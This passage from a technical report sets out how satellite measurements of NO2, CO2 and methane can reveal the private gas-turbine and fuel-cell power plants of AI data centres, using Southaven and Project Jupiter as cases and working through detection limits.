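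The usual way to calculate emissions is the cross-sectional flux method. An analyst adds up the NO2 along a line across the plume, which gives the mass of NO2 in each meter of the plume's length. The rest is one formula:

- NOx emission rate = NO2 per meter of plume × wind speed × ratio of NOx to NO2 ÷ share of NOx remaining

The last two terms change as the plume travels, because ozone gradually converts much of the NO in fresh exhaust to NO2, and other reactions remove NOx from the air. Kuhlmann and colleagues use a formula, based on detailed simulations of a German coal plant, in which total NOx is 2.9 times NO2 at the stack, 1.9 times after 27 minutes and about 1.3 times later. They also assume that NOx has an average lifetime of 2.5 hours, so in a wind of 3 meters a second, 43% of it would be gone 15 km downwind.

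The same formula can predict the signal from a plant of known size. A 100 MW plant of simple-cycle turbines without selective catalytic reduction (SCR) emits about 46 kg of NOx an hour. Assume a plume 10 km wide, a wind of 4 meters a second, a NOx-to-NO2 ratio of 1.38 and no decay:

- 46 kg per hour ÷ 1.38 = 33 kg of NO2 per hour, or 9.3 grams per second
- 9.3 grams per second ÷ 4 meters per second = 2.3 grams per meter of plume
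- 2.3 grams ÷ 10,000 meters of width = 0.23 milligrams per square meter, or 0.3 quadrillion molecules per square centimeter

That would raise the column around Southaven by about 14%. With SCR, the same plant would raise it by about 1%.

### Satellites that can measure NO2

| | TROPOMI | TEMPO | Sentinel-2 and Landsat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Worldwide | North America, from about Mexico City to Canada's oil sands | Land worldwide |
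| Frequency | Daily, at about 1:30 p.m. | Hourly in daylight | Every few days |
| Pixel size | 3.5 × 5.5 km | 2.1 × 4.4 km | 10–60 m |
| Start of record | 2018 | 2023 | Decades ago for Landsat, 2015 for Sentinel-2 |
| Suitable plants | Large plants, after averaging | Large plants, after averaging | Very strong sources over bright, even ground |

TEMPO, a NASA instrument, stays above the same point on the equator, so it can observe North America all day. A South Korean instrument, GEMS, does the same for much of Asia.

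Sentinel-2 and Landsat were built to photograph land, but Varon, Jervis and colleagues (2024) showed in *Quantifying NOx point sources with Landsat and Sentinel-2 satellite observations* that large NO2 plumes are also visible in the satellites' blue bands. In favorable conditions, the researchers could distinguish individual power plants and even individual stacks. According to ESA's *Detecting nitrogen dioxide from power plants with Sentinel-2* (2024), they used images from 2009 to 2021 to show that emissions from one power plant in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, peaked in summer, when people use air conditioning most.

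Years later, an analyst could use the same archive to check when a large desert plant started up. The method is much less suited to places like Southaven. The land around Memphis is mostly green, and Varon told ESA that the satellites can perform poorly over dark surfaces and complex terrain.

### Tests against reported emissions

Some power plants measure their own NOx emissions and publish the results, so researchers can check satellite estimates against them. Kuhlmann and colleagues used TROPOMI to estimate the 2021 emissions of six European and 12 American plants. Each plant emitted more than 3,000 metric tons a year, or about 340 kg an hour. Turbines without SCR would have to generate roughly 740 MW to emit that much.

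The yearly estimates averaged 9% above the reported figures when those figures included every large source within 30 km. Changing the chemistry by taking the ratio and lifetime from a coarser global model had a much larger effect, making the estimates 31% too low.

Neighboring plants caused the worst errors. The Hunter plant in Utah is 25 km from another coal plant, and on one day the two plumes overlapped. The satellite estimate was 36,700 metric tons of NOx a year, about twice the two plants' combined reported emissions. The formula had treated the second plant's fresh exhaust as if it had traveled farther and already lost much of its NOx.

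Satellites can also miss weak plumes. TROPOMI detected no plume at Miami Fort, an Ohio plant, on a day when the plant was emitting at a rate of 2,300 metric tons a year, or about 260 kg an hour. About 570 MW of turbines without SCR would emit at the same rate. The wind was fairly strong that day, and the plume might have been detectable on a calmer day or in an average of many days.

### Gauld and colleagues' estimate for Southaven

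Gauld and colleagues first compared TEMPO maps for April to July of 2025 and 2026. The average nitrogen dioxide column within 10 km of the turbines rose by half, and the peak moved from the Memphis urban area to the pixel just north of the turbines. A public gas plant 1.5 km away emitted only about 20 kg of NOx an hour in both periods, so it could not explain the change, and neither could slightly weaker winds.

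They then estimated emissions for every two weeks from August 2025 to August 2026:

1. They discarded cloudy scenes and those with winds below 3 meters a second.
2. They rotated the remaining scenes to a common wind direction and averaged them.
3. They subtracted a background map from December 2024 to June 2025, before the turbines arrived.
4. They calculated the flux at several distances downwind and averaged the highest fifth of the results, to avoid the parts of the plume where NO2 has not yet formed or has already decayed.
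5. They multiplied by 1.38 to convert NO2 to NOx.
6. They multiplied again by 1.78, because the same method had underestimated emissions by that factor at seven power plants with their own monitors.

A plume first appeared in December 2025, at 530 ± 220 kg of NOx an hour. Emissions averaged 870 ± 165 kg an hour from March to mid-August 2026. The highest estimate was about 1,250 kg an hour, in August.

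### Qiang and colleagues' search

Qiang and colleagues mainly tested whether the increase was unusual and whether the turbines had caused it. They matched each TEMPO scan from 2026 with scans from the same date and hour in 2024 and 2025. For each scan, they took the average NO2 column within 5 km of the turbines and subtracted the average 10 to 20 km away. They gave more weight to the surrounding areas that most resembled the site in traffic, land use and earlier NO2 levels.

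From April to July, this difference rose by 1.10 quadrillion molecules per square centimeter, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.58 to 1.66. TROPOMI, a different instrument in a different orbit, measured a rise of 0.79. The difference in its data never exceeded 0.21 in the same months of 2019 to 2025.

The researchers then used TROPOMI to compare Southaven with 655 other urban locations. They scored each location's 2026 change against its own history, so that a place with erratic pollution would not rank highly by chance. Southaven scored 4.63, and no other location scored above 1.82. The highest score for any location from 2020 to 2025 was 2.68.

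Another test is more relevant to a wide-area search because it did not start with a list of sites. A program searched TEMPO data for lasting increases in nitrogen dioxide anywhere in the contiguous United States. Southaven ranked first in all 12 usable versions of the search that covered April to July in full. In versions that used fewer months, it sometimes ranked second to a wildfire in Colorado. For August and September, it ranked first among 227,072 grid cells.

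This is strong evidence that an analyst could have found the fleet without a tip, but only because the fleet was new. When the researchers ranked places by 2026 pollution instead of by the change in pollution, Southaven came ninth, behind long-established cities and industrial centers. A search for increases would miss a power plant that was already running when the satellite record began.

The turbines very likely caused the extra NO2. When the researchers rotated every year's scans to match the 2026 winds, the extra NO2 lay downwind of the site, but the effect nearly disappeared when they used the 2024 or 2025 winds. The increase also grew by about 0.16 quadrillion for each additional 100 MW of turbines without SCR. To cause the increase on their own, the two nearby public power plants would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they reported.

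### Why the emission estimates differ

Qiang and colleagues' figure of 216 kg of NOx an hour from April to July comes from their engineering inventory, which is based on operating records. It disagrees with Gauld and colleagues' estimate, which comes from satellite data.

The two periods overlap almost completely, so timing cannot explain the fourfold gap. The calibration could explain part of it. Without its factor of 1.78, the satellite estimate would fall from 870 to 489 kg an hour, which is still more than twice the inventory.

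There are good reasons to apply some correction. Other researchers have also found that TEMPO underestimates emissions from large power plants, by between 30% and 75%. But seven isolated power plants may not be a good guide to a cluster of trailer-mounted turbines in a city. Kuhlmann and colleagues note that the right chemical correction is larger for stronger sources. If the inventory is right, Southaven is a weak source by power plant standards, so a factor of 1.78 may be too high.

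Gauld and colleagues also lost much of the signal when they discarded scenes with winds below 3 meters a second. They did this because the flux calculation becomes unreliable in still air. In the other team's data, scenes with such light winds made up 37% of the observations from April to July but accounted for about three-quarters of the increase.

Gauld and colleagues divided by installed capacity instead of actual output, which affects their emission rate per megawatt-hour but not their total per hour. If some turbines were idle, that total is even harder to explain. At the inventory's rate of 0.46 kg per MWh, the 933.5 MW of turbines without SCR that they counted would emit about 430 kg an hour even if every unit ran at full power.

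Gas deliveries to the site also support the lower figure. However, the inventory fits the late-summer data poorly. The increase in NO2 in August and September was 2.4 times as large as in April to July, while capacity without SCR grew by only 20%. Qiang and colleagues attribute about a third of the difference between the two periods to weaker winds. Gauld and colleagues also found the highest emissions in August. The turbines may have been emitting more NOx per unit of fuel by then, perhaps because the water injection that cools their flames was working badly, but neither team tested this.

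The inventory is probably more accurate for spring and may be much too low for late summer. Stack tests at Southaven would be the simplest way to check this. Satellite measurements will provide another test in 2027, when most of the turbines without SCR are due to shut down. If those turbines caused the increase, NO2 should fall sharply.

### Conflicting findings at Colossus 1

The evidence is weaker for Colossus 1, the company's first data center in Memphis. *We Are the Last of the Forgotten* (Chow, 2025), a TIME investigation published that August, reported data linking the site to surges in pollution in a historically Black part of the city. Earlier that summer, the City of Memphis had said that brief ground tests near the site found no dangerous levels of pollution.

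Both findings could be accurate. A satellite measures all the NO2 between the ground and the upper atmosphere, and the total can rise while the air people breathe stays within health limits. A few days of ground tests can also miss the plume if the wind carries it away from the test sites.

Qiang and colleagues compared TEMPO data around Colossus 1 for September to November 2024 with the same months of 2023. NO2 rose by 0.25 quadrillion molecules per square centimeter, but the confidence interval ran from 0.00 to 0.46. The Tennessee Valley Authority's Allen gas plant is 1.7 km away, and changes in its emissions could have caused some or all of the increase, so the researchers did not attribute it to Colossus 1.

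### The smallest detectable plant

Qiang and colleagues estimated how far the fleet's emissions could have fallen before the April to July increase stopped being statistically significant. They assumed that the increase is proportional to emissions and that the random variation stays the same:

- 216 kg per hour × (1.10 − 0.58) ÷ 1.10 = about 101 kg per hour

A source emitting at exactly that rate would be missed about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, a source would have to emit about 150 kg an hour. Gauld and colleagues give no detection limit, but their two-week estimates scatter by 213 kg an hour. A source would need to emit about twice that to stand out in a single two-week average.

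The next table converts these rates into average output, using the inventory's 0.46 kg per MWh for turbines without SCR and 0.04 kg for those with it.

| Test at a known site | NOx (kg per hour) | Turbines without SCR | Turbines with SCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months of data, Qiang and colleagues | 101 | 220 MW | 2.5 GW |
| Same test, 80% chance of detection | 150 | 330 MW | 3.8 GW |
| One two-week average, Gauld and colleagues | about 430 | 930 MW | 11 GW |

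A site of 220 MW could run about 170,000 H100s. A site of 2.5 GW could run about 1.9 million.

The dispute over Southaven's emissions barely affects the 220 MW figure. If the fleet really emitted 870 kg an hour, the same formula would put the detection limit at about 410 kg an hour instead of 101. But each megawatt-hour would also have produced four times as much NOx, so a plant with similar turbines would still become detectable at about 220 MW. The limit for plants with SCR would rise to about 10 GW, because their emission rate comes from permits and stack tests elsewhere and would not change.

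Detection should be easier away from cities. Qiang and colleagues calculated that they could have detected an increase of about 0.2 quadrillion at a data center under construction in rural Richland Parish, Louisiana, compared with 0.77 quadrillion at Southaven. If each kilogram of emissions raises NO2 by the same amount at both sites, an increase of 0.2 quadrillion corresponds to about 40 kg an hour, or 85 MW of turbines without SCR. The rural site's advantage may be smaller than this comparison suggests, because much of the variation at Southaven came from the plume shifting with the wind. Before the turbines arrived, the detectable increase at Southaven was 0.33 quadrillion, equivalent to about 140 MW.

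A wide-area search needs a stronger signal than a check of one site because some of the many places searched will show increases by chance. In the comparison of 656 urban locations, a source about 60% as strong as Southaven would still have matched the highest score from previous years. Such a source would emit about 125 kg an hour, which corresponds to about 270 MW of generation without SCR.

These sizes apply only to gas turbines. Diesel generators can emit far more NOx per MWh. US rules allow large emergency units to emit about 6.4 kg of NOx and unburned fuel combined per MWh. At that rate, a 16 MW diesel plant would emit 101 kg an hour. A data center that ran on its backup generators for months might be easier to detect than a much larger turbine plant.

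### The effect of SCR

SCR removes about 90% of a turbine's NOx, and with it most of the signal. The ten turbines at Stargate's on-site plant in Abilene, Texas, all have SCR and would emit between 7 and 14 kg of NOx an hour at their full output of 360 MW. Qiang and colleagues compared TEMPO data there for April to July 2026 with the same months of 2024 and could not distinguish the change from zero.

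Finding no NO2 is therefore poor evidence that a region has no private power plants. At a site with good data, it can rule out several hundred megawatts of turbines without SCR, but it is very weak evidence against turbines with SCR.

An analyst would need evidence other than nitrogen dioxide to find plants with SCR, such as the permanent one planned at Southaven. SCR requires regular deliveries of ammonia and somewhere to store it, both of which an analyst could look for. The catalyst housings also make the exhaust equipment bulkier, which may be visible in high-resolution optical images.

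### Clouds, winter and delay

Clouds hide the NO2 below them, so researchers who use TEMPO commonly discard a pixel if cloud covers more than about a fifth of it. *Capability demonstration of a JEDI-based system for TEMPO assimilation* (2025) uses a stricter limit of 15%, and also excludes measurements taken when the sun is more than 70 degrees from overhead. North of about 46.5 degrees latitude, the sun stays below that limit all day on the winter solstice, so TEMPO would provide no usable data for Canada's oil sands for part of the winter under this rule.

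TROPOMI has the same problem. Kuhlmann and colleagues obtained between 38 and 170 usable estimates for each power plant from a year of daily passes. Only 12% of the European estimates came from winter, and in January only one of the six plants had an estimate, a large outlier that the automatic checks failed to remove.

Comparing years leaves even fewer usable days, because the sky must be clear on the same date each year. When Qiang and colleagues required low cloud cover in all three years, they had only 12 to 40 dates left, depending on the season and the cloud limit. The increase at Southaven was still significant, but a smaller one might not have been.

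Averaging also takes time. In a test that added data month by month from February 2026, Qiang and colleagues first found a significant increase when they included May, nine months after the first Southaven turbines arrived in August 2025. Much of that delay came from the fleet's slow start. Seven of the first eight units had SCR, and estimated emissions in the inventory were no more than 120 kg an hour through March. Detection took two months once the fleet began expanding rapidly in April.

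Gauld and colleagues' earlier detection, in December, is less certain. Their estimate of 530 kg an hour is more than four times the inventory's highest figure for that period. Doubling the stated uncertainty gives a range of about 90 to 970 kg an hour, which barely includes that figure. An analyst at the time might reasonably have waited for more data before identifying the source as a power plant.

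Even two months of averaging may be too slow to detect trailer-mounted turbines, because a fleet that ran for a few weeks might be moved before its emissions stood out in the average. Most AI sites run for years, so the delay is less of a problem for finding them than for stopping them early.

Outside North America, an analyst would have to rely mainly on TROPOMI or on an hourly instrument covering the region being searched. Southaven ranked first in the national comparison using TROPOMI data alone, so a plant of that size should be detectable in many other countries. It would be harder to find in an industrial region such as eastern China, where the background is higher and many other sources of NOx start up or close every year.

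## Imaging carbon dioxide and methane plumes

Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) removes most of a gas plant's NOx but none of its carbon dioxide (CO2). A 100 MW plant of simple-cycle turbines emits about 58 metric tons of CO2 an hour with or without SCR, so an analyst who could measure that CO2 could estimate the plant's fuel use without knowing how much NOx had been removed.

The plant's CO2 is hard to detect because the air already holds about 6.5 kg of CO2 above each square meter of ground. If the exhaust spread into a plume 10 km wide in a wind of 4 meters a second, it would add only 0.4 grams per square meter, or 0.006%. Without SCR, the same plume would raise the NO2 column around Southaven by about 14%.

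The plume is much easier to detect before it spreads. In a wind of 3 meters a second, a plume 100 meters wide adds about 54 grams of CO2 per square meter, or 0.8% of the background amount. An instrument needs pixels of about 30 meters to measure the plume at that width, and satellites with pixels that small have begun to measure CO2 from individual plants.

### From a plume image to an emission rate

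Tanager-1, launched in August 2024, is the best-documented of these satellites. Planet Labs operates it in partnership with Carbon Mapper, a nonprofit that publishes the emissions it finds. It carries an imaging spectrometer, which records a full spectrum of reflected sunlight for every pixel. Duren, Cusworth and colleagues (2025), in *The Carbon Mapper emissions monitoring system*, describe how they turn an image into an emission rate:

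1. Software searches each pixel for extra absorption at the wavelengths of CO2 (1,900–2,100 nanometers) or methane (2,200–2,400 nanometers).
2. An analyst checks that the plume begins at a believable source on the ground.
3. Software outlines the plume and adds up the extra gas inside it, leaving out anything more than 2.5 km from the source.
4. It converts that mass to a rate:

- Emission rate = extra gas in the plume × wind speed ÷ plume length

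For example, a 2 km plume containing 10.8 tons of extra CO2 in a wind of 3 meters a second implies an emission rate of 16.2 kg a second, or 58 tons an hour. The wind speed comes from a weather model with a grid of 3 km in the United States and 9 km elsewhere. If the model's wind speed is 30% too high, the estimated emission rate will also be 30% too high. The estimate covers only the moment the image was taken, so a plant running at half load will look half its size.

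### Instruments and their detection limits

The next table combines figures from Duren and colleagues with the instruments' general specifications. The limits assume favorable conditions and are not all defined the same way.

| Instrument | Pixel size | Coverage | CO2 limit (tons per hour) | Methane limit (kg per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanager-1 | 30 m | Strips about 20 km wide, over 200,000 square km a day | 10–19 | 64–126 |
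| EnMAP (Germany) | 30 m | Strips 30 km wide, on request | Shown only at large plants | About 1,000 or more |
| PRISMA (Italy) | 30 m | Strips 30 km wide, on request | No comparable figure | About 1,000 or more |
| GHGSat (12 satellites) | 25 m | Known sites, 12 × 12 km at a time | Mainly a methane system | 120–180 |
| OCO-3 (space station) | About 2 km | Narrow strips and small maps | About 1,600 | Not measured |
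| Research aircraft | 3–8 m | Wherever they may fly | About 8 | 5–10 |

TROPOMI maps NO2 over the whole world every day, but none of these satellites has daily global coverage. At one Algerian gas site that Carbon Mapper watched closely, Tanager-1 took images about once a month. A second Tanager launched on October 1, 2026, according to Pollution Online's *Tanager 2 Launch To Scale Up Carbon Mapper's Methane Impact* (2026). Planet plans to have four, but Duren and colleagues think tracking 90% of the world's large emitters will probably take ten or more.

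Europe's planned CO2M satellites, the first of which is due to launch no earlier than 2027, would cover far more ground, in strips over 250 km wide, and would measure NO2 at the same time. Their pixels will be 2 km across, which makes small plants hard to detect. Assuming a precision of 0.7 parts per million, the formula that Duren and colleagues use for Tanager-1 would give CO2M a detection limit of roughly 470 tons of CO2 an hour, about as much as 800 MW of simple-cycle turbines emit.

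### Would a 100 MW or 1 GW site show?

The next table converts the CO2 limits into the average output of a gas-fired plant.

| Limit | Simple-cycle turbines | Gas engines | Combined-cycle plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research aircraft (8 tons per hour) | 14 MW | 17 MW | 20 MW |
| Tanager-1, most sensitive mode (10) | 17 MW | 21 MW | 25 MW |
| Tanager-1, standard mode (19) | 33 MW | 40 MW | 47 MW |
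| Tanager-1, design goal (100) | 170 MW | 210 MW | 250 MW |
| OCO-3 (1,600) | 2.7 GW | 3.4 GW | 4.0 GW |

The two lower Tanager-1 limits are optimistic. Duren and colleagues calculated them from the noise in the images, assuming that one or two pixels are enough to recognize a plume, which they acknowledge is generally too few in practice. They also assumed fairly bright ground, a sun halfway up the sky and a wind of 3 meters a second. Doubling the wind speed doubles the limits. The stricter design goal is a 90% chance of detecting a source of 100 tons an hour.

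A 1 GW site with simple-cycle turbines emits 584 tons an hour, almost six times the design goal, so it should show in a single clear image. A 100 MW site emits three to six times the calculated minimum but only 58% of the goal. Tanager-1 could probably detect it in good conditions, though nobody seems to have tested this on a plant that small. The generators' layout makes detection slightly harder, because a one-hectare yard spreads the exhaust over about nine pixels before the wind carries it away. A 10 MW site emits less than any of these limits.

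For a wide-area search, 33 MW is the more relevant of the calculated limits because Tanager-1's most sensitive mode covers strips at most 62 km long, compared with 443 km in standard mode. The satellite can image 200,000 square km a day, so covering all of Texas would take three or four days if skies were clear and it imaged nothing else. Carbon Mapper directs much of its share of the imaging toward oil fields, landfills and other likely methane sources. But it checks every Tanager image for plumes, including those taken for other purposes, and publishes the results 30 days later, so an analyst can search the archive for a suspected site at no cost.

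A clear image with no plume would be good evidence that no gigawatt-scale gas plant was running at the site at that moment, even one with SCR that NO2 data could easily miss. It would be weak evidence against a 100 MW plant and no evidence against a 10 MW one.

### Plants that satellites have measured

By August 2025, Carbon Mapper had found about 1,200 CO2 plumes in Tanager-1 images. The published examples are mostly very large. Payload's *Carbon Mapper Spots First Methane Plumes from Tanager 1* gives a preliminary estimate of 600 tons an hour for the Kendal coal plant in South Africa. In 2026, Carbon Mapper highlighted plumes of 305 tons an hour in Vietnam and 1,600 tons an hour at an industrial site in South Korea. The Vietnam plume, the smallest of these, equals the emissions of about 520 MW of simple-cycle turbines.

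Imaging can also detect CO2 from gas-fired power plants. In an image of Bahrain taken on April 1, 2025, Duren and colleagues found CO2 plumes from two gas-fired plants and eight methane plumes from oil and gas production. They do not give the plants' output, so we cannot infer from this image how small a plant the method can detect.

Borger, Beirle and colleagues (2025), in *High-resolution observations of NO2 and CO2 emission plumes from EnMAP satellite measurements*, used the German satellite EnMAP to measure NO2 and CO2 in the plumes of individual power plants in Saudi Arabia and South Africa. The Max Planck Institute for Chemistry's *German satellite measures CO2 and NO2 simultaneously from power plant emissions* (2025) describes this as a first. EnMAP was built to study land surfaces, and its spectrometer separates wavelengths much less finely than gas spectrometers normally do, so many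 researchers had assumed it could not measure these gases reliably.

One of the plants was Matla, a South African coal plant that the EnMAP satellite imaged on October 5, 2023 (EnMAP, 2025). Matla has a capacity of about 3,600 MW, far more than most private plants at data centers, so the result does not show that EnMAP could detect a 100 MW site.

EnMAP's small pixels help identify which plant a plume comes from. Wagner, Beirle and Borger (2024) reported in *High-resolution satellite measurements of NO2 and CO2*, an earlier summary of the work, that they could separate the plumes of plants only a few hundred meters apart. At Southaven, the public gas plant 1.5 km from the turbines falls within the same TEMPO pixel or the next one, but an image with 30-meter pixels should show two distinct plumes.

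Measuring CO2 and NO2 together could also show what kind of plant produced a plume. Simple-cycle turbines emit about 0.8 kg of NOx per ton of CO2 without SCR and 0.07 kg with it. A strong CO2 plume with almost no NO2 would therefore suggest a large plant with SCR.

### Checks against metered emissions

The published checks on Tanager-1's accuracy are for methane. In one Arizona test, a research team released methane at a metered 859 kg an hour, and Carbon Mapper estimated 775 kg an hour from the satellite image, about 10% too low. The smallest release it detected was 99 kg an hour. These tests were not blind, because Carbon Mapper was cooperating with the team that released the gas. *Satellites accurately detect methane emissions in large-scale test* (Heath, October 2026) reported good results from a larger trial of methane satellites.

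An older method for estimating CO2 has been checked for longer against power plants' own monitors. In *A methodology to constrain carbon dioxide emissions from coal-fired power plants*, Duncan, Krotkov and colleagues estimated NOx emissions from satellite images of NO2, then multiplied them by the usual ratio of CO2 to NOx for each type of coal and boiler. At eight large American coal plants, the estimates differed from the metered CO2 by 8% on average, but individual three-year averages scattered by 41%. Those eight were the only plants, out of an initial 21 isolated ones, that gave valid results for every period.

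That method would work badly on an unknown gas plant, because SCR can change the ratio of CO2 to NOx more than tenfold. Duncan and colleagues could correct for SCR because they knew which plants had it.

Climate TRACE, a coalition that publishes emissions estimates for individual plants worldwide, works around the CO2 problem differently. *Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE* (2025) describes software that estimates a plant's output from the visible water vapor above its cooling towers or wet exhaust scrubbers. Only 4% of the world's plants have suitable structures, though they produce about 43% of the CO2 from fossil-fuel power. For the rest, Climate TRACE multiplies known capacity by a national average. Simple-cycle turbines and engines have no such towers, and a covert plant would not be in the database, so a site's absence from Climate TRACE's map is not evidence that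 no plant is there.

### No published CO2 measurement of a data center's plant

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a satellite measurement of CO2 or methane from a data center's own power plant. Gauld and colleagues measured only NOx at Southaven.

The lack of a measurement reflects where researchers have looked more than what the satellites can do. *Satellites Catch a 3.4-Mile Methane Cloud Over the Gas Line* (Faisal, 2026) reports that gas flows to the Southaven plant rose from about 150,000 MMBtu a day in late May to more than 300,000 by late November. Burning 300,000 MMBtu a day emits about 660 tons of CO2 an hour, more than the preliminary estimate for Kendal. Tanager-1 should easily detect that in a clear image, and the gas deliveries would provide a good independent check on the result. This would be the most useful test of CO2 imaging for finding private power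 plants, and would not need the operator's cooperation.

### Methane from engines, leaks and venting

Methane has a much lower background concentration than CO2, so satellites can detect far smaller amounts of it. But a gas-fired power plant is designed to burn its methane, and the amount that escapes depends on the generating equipment.

Turbines burn almost all of the methane in their fuel. By EPA's general emission factor, a 1 GW plant of simple-cycle turbines would emit about 11 kg of methane an hour, well below every satellite's detection limit. Piston engines let a larger share escape unburned, which engineers call methane slip. EPA's 2000 factor for lean-burn engines is 1.25 pounds of methane per MMBtu, or about 3% of the fuel. At that rate, 100 MW of engines would emit about 500 kg an hour, four to eight times Tanager-1's calculated detection limit. At 1% slip, they would emit about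 170 kg an hour, still above that limit.

Methane may therefore reveal an engine plant at least as well as CO2 does. With 3% slip, the calculated limits correspond to 13–25 MW of engines, compared with 21–40 MW for CO2. But slip varies widely between models, newer engines may emit less methane than EPA's old factor implies, and the gas would come from dozens of stacks instead of one. An analyst could not estimate the plant's output in megawatts from its methane without knowing the engine model.

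Leaks at taps, valves and meters add to the total but are a poor guide to a plant's size. A well-sealed 1 GW plant may leak almost nothing, while one broken pipe can emit more methane than any power plant. In October 2024, Tanager-1 detected a gathering line leaking about 7,100 kg of methane an hour in the Permian Basin, the oil region of West Texas and New Mexico. The operator reported a prompt repair, and an image 15 days later showed no methane.

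Crews also release gas on purpose when they start up or shut down equipment. Emptying 3 km of 40 cm-wide pipe at 60 times atmospheric pressure would release roughly 15 tons of gas. A satellite could detect that, but only if it passed over before the gas dispersed.

### Gas infrastructure and false leads

The only methane plume that satellite observations have linked to a data center's power supply came from the Lake Cormorant compressor station in DeSoto County, Mississippi, on the pipeline that supplies the Southaven turbines. On October 5, 2026, the station vented about 12 million cubic feet of gas in 20 minutes. Ferreira (2026), in *Pipeline feeding xAI's Colossus 2 data center vents 219 tonnes*, attributes the release to a loss of air pressure in the station's safety systems. The investigative outlet Data Desk estimated that the release contained 219 metric tons of methane. Scientists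 at the Netherlands' space research organization said at least three satellites had observed the cloud, which stretched up to 3.4 miles.

Few people might have known about the release without the satellites. 凤凰网's *马斯克xAI供气站疑放气219吨甲烷，卫星拍到气团飘过高中附近* (2026), a Chinese news report on Data Desk's findings, says the local emergency agency received no notice that day. The release was about four times the size at which federal rules usually require companies to report an accidental leak, but the station's owner said the rules did not require a report in this case.

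The vented gas would have fueled the turbines for about an hour at November's rate, but the plume did not reveal them. An analyst who traced the plume to its source would have found a pipeline company's compressor station on a line that also serves other customers. Data Desk could connect the plume to the data center because the gas's route was already known.

Compressor stations are particularly hard to distinguish from engine-powered data centers because their turbines or engines can also emit both CO2 and methane. In the Permian Basin, where developers are planning some of the largest private plants, methane plumes are so common that another one gives little reason to suspect a data center. Repeated images help somewhat, because engines running a data center should emit at a steady rate, while leaks and venting often stop. Of the methane sources that Tanager-1 has detected more than once,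 only about 30% were emitting in at least half of its images of them.

A single estimate of the emission rate is also a poor guide to the size of a source. *Analysis of Local Methane Emissions Using Near-Simultaneous Multi-Satellite Observations* (2025) compared images of a compressor station in Turkmenistan that three satellites took within 80 minutes of each other. The estimates were 18.5 tons of methane an hour from GHGSat, 12.3 from PRISMA and 37.7 from EnMAP. The leak may have changed in that time, but the researchers also note that EnMAP's images have much less noise than PRISMA's.

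### The gas camera at Colossus 1

An observer on the ground can film a plant's exhaust with an optical gas imaging camera, an infrared camera that oil companies and regulators use to find methane leaks. Sharon Wilson, director of the environmental group Oilfield Witness, filmed the turbines at Colossus 1 in Memphis on May 13, 2025. According to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* (2025), the footage shows large plumes, invisible to the naked eye, drifting off the site. Tim Doty, a former Texas environmental regulator who has used these cameras for decades, reviewed the video and called the plume significant.

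The footage is good evidence that turbines were running that day. It was useful because the local chamber of commerce had said earlier in May that the turbines were "being demobilized". The camera needed only a line of sight, so filming did not require permission to enter the site.

The infrared imagery is much weaker evidence for DeSmog's statement that the plumes contained large volumes of unburned methane. The camera detects infrared light at wavelengths that methane absorbs and emits, but hot exhaust can also show up at those wavelengths, partly because it contains water vapor. A plume's brightness depends on its temperature and the background as well as on the amount of gas. By EPA's emission factor, even 400 MW of turbines would emit only about 4 kg of methane an hour. Faulty burners could emit far more. Inside Climate News' *In South Memphis, Elon Musk's Colossus Operated Gas Turbines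 Without Appropriate Permits* quotes Wilson on "horrific amounts of pollution", but neither it nor DeSmog gives a measured rate. A stack test would measure the turbines' methane emissions.

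## Power without combustion

Most of the traces described so far come from burning fuel. Some private plants generate power without burning fuel, and others need no regular fuel supply. However, a 100 MW data center gives off 100 MW of heat from its computers and cooling equipment, whatever its power source.

### How fuel cells avoid NOx

In a Bloom Energy fuel cell, a thin ceramic layer separates natural gas from air. Steam breaks the gas down into simpler fuel. Charged oxygen atoms cross the ceramic from the air side and react with that fuel, producing electricity, water, heat and CO2. The New Mexico Environment Department's *Statement of Basis* (2026) for a fuel cell plant's draft air permit gives the operating temperature as 700–900°C. That is too cool to form much NOx, even without exhaust treatment.

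The plant is planned for Project Jupiter, the Oracle and OpenAI campus in southern New Mexico. The draft permit, New Mexico Environment Department's *New Source Review Permit* (2026), allows 2,462 MW of Bloom cells and sets yearly limits on gas, electricity and emissions. The next table scales those limits down to 100 MW.

| For 100 MW | Fuel cells | Simple-cycle turbines |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gas (million cubic feet per day) | 15.2 | 25.7 |
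| CO2 (metric tons per hour) | 35–37 | 58 |
| NOx (kg per hour) | 0.16 | 46, or 4 with SCR |
| Heat released at the power plant (MW) | 91 | 222 |
| Generating units | about 310 | 6, with spares |

The whole 2,462 MW plant would emit about as much NOx as 100 MW of turbines with selective catalytic reduction (SCR), so satellites that measure NO2 could not detect it. The NOx figure is a draft limit, and nobody has measured emissions from a plant this large. State staff noted that some estimated pollutant concentrations had doubled in recent modeling, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026). But even if the true NOx rate were ten times the draft limit, emissions from a 100 MW plant would be far below what satellites can detect.

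Carbon dioxide is a much better trace. A 100 MW fuel cell plant emits two to four times the Tanager-1 satellite's calculated detection limit, but only about a third of its more cautious design goal. A CO2 plume with no measurable NO2 could therefore come from either fuel cells or turbines with SCR, and an analyst would need a sharp image to tell which.

Fuel cells also still need a gas supply, which is another trace of the plant. At full output, Project Jupiter's cells would use about 96% of the capacity of the campus's proposed pipeline, so an analyst could estimate the plant's size separately from the pipeline and the permit and get similar results.

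Methane is less useful. Crews must sometimes purge the vessels that remove sulfur from the gas, but one purge releases only about 26 kg of methane. The draft permit lists 780,900 cubic feet for one start-up at one sulfur-removal unit. This is probably a mislabeled yearly total, because it is exactly 570 times the volume of a vessel, and 570 is the proposed yearly limit on start-up purges. An analyst who took the figure literally would expect a 15-ton methane release that a satellite might detect.

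### What a fuel cell plant looks like

Axios' *In the AI boom, this energy company is suddenly flying high* (2026) describes Bloom's units as about the size of shipping containers. If each takes up 30 square meters, 310 of them would cover almost a hectare, and access roads and gas equipment might double the area. An analyst could see such a yard at 50 cm resolution but might mistake it for batteries or backup generators.

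Thermal images should show a broad warm area instead of a few very hot points. Project Jupiter's plant would have 2,275 exhaust stacks, about 92 per 100 MW, each releasing roughly 1 MW of heat. A 30 MW turbine releases more than 60 MW of heat through a single stack.

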